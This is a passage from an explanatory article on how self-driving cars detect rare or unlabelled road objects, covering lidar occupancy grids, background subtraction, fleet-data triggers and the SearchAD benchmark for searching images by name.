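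The main weakness of this approach is that it can miss small and flat objects. If the lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres. A cone 0.75 metres high reflects three or four of them, but a plank 5 centimetres thick may lie between two beams and reflect none. Spray, exhaust fumes and tall grass can also look solid. A car with only cameras must estimate distances from the images to fill in the grid, and errors in those estimates can hide an obstacle or create a false one.

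If an object's occupied cells in the grid shift between measurements, software can infer that the object is moving and project that movement over the next few seconds. This method works poorly for an object that is about to start moving. A motorcycle waiting at a junction and a cone beside it are both stationary, but if the motorcycle accelerates at 3 m/s², it will have moved 6 metres after two seconds. The car will slow down for every cone if the software treats all unnamed objects as possible motorcycles, but treating them all as fixed can repeat the error of the Uber software in Tempe.

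Geometry also doesn't indicate that a row of cones closes the lane behind it.

Fixed cameras can use a much simpler method that doesn't classify objects. Lopes, Lira and colleagues (2026), in *Data collection from highways*, counted vehicles by comparing each video frame with a running average of earlier frames and marking whatever had changed. The method needs no training images and runs on a small, cheap computer. In a field test, it counted 91% of vehicles correctly, compared with 37.5% for a tracking program with the same computing power.

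The same method would be of little use for cones seen from a car, because almost every pixel changes when the camera moves. Even with a fixed camera, a cone that stays in place gradually becomes part of the average. If each new frame makes up 2% of the average, 13% of the cone's original contrast remains after 100 frames. But Lopes and colleagues also use the method to collect pictures of moving objects for training a detector, which can help when nobody has labelled the class yet.

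### Searching fleet data for rare objects

Many of these remedies need images of the missing objects. Manufacturers with many cars on the road have an advantage in collecting them, but they can't upload and label everything the cameras record. *SearchAD*, several of whose researchers work at Mercedes-Benz, describes large-scale collection from customers' cars as infeasible without filters that recognise the wanted scenes.

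Such a filter, or trigger, can greatly reduce the number of images annotators have to check. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a mattress on the road, and a trigger selects half of these images and 0.1% of all others. From a million images, it would select about 1,050, of which 50 would show a mattress. Annotators could check these in a day or two, but to find all 100 mattress images they would have to look through the full million.

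The 50 images that the trigger misses are probably the harder ones, such as a mattress at night or half hidden behind a car, so training on the other 50 will improve the detector least where it is weakest. The trigger also misses ladders and canoes unless they happen to look like a mattress. A developer who didn't think to include a class in the label set may not think to write a trigger for it either.

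*SearchAD* measured how well current models can search for rare objects by name. Annotators checked all 423,798 images in the collection for 90 rare classes, including traffic cones, wheelchairs and police motorcycles. This took over 7,000 hours across eight months, or more than a minute per image. With these labels, the researchers could count what each search missed.

| Search method | Mean average precision |
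|---|---|
| NARADIO, the best model, given text | 14.3% |
| NARADIO, given five example pictures | 8.3% |
| BLIP2, given text | 9.1% |
| BLIP2, given text, after training on *SearchAD* | 12.1% |

For a class with 100 matching images, NARADIO's top 100 results would include only about 18 of them on average. Some errors were understandable, such as ambulances in a search for medical staff or a dirty windscreen in a search for fog. Models that could process larger images did better on small objects. These searches used general-purpose models, and a manufacturer's purpose-built cone detector could do much better.

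Developers could depend less on names by saving a recording when the driver brakes hard and the system gave no warning, or when lidar detects an obstacle that the camera detector doesn't report. The filter used to build CODA made this lidar comparison. These triggers would also miss some objects, because drivers don't brake for every hazard and cars without lidar can't make the comparison.

A random sample has no such bias, but it is inefficient. If an object appears in one image out of 10,000, annotators would have to check 10,000 random images for a 63% chance that at least one contains it. Even a small random sample, though, can reveal common objects that the label list and the triggers both leave out.
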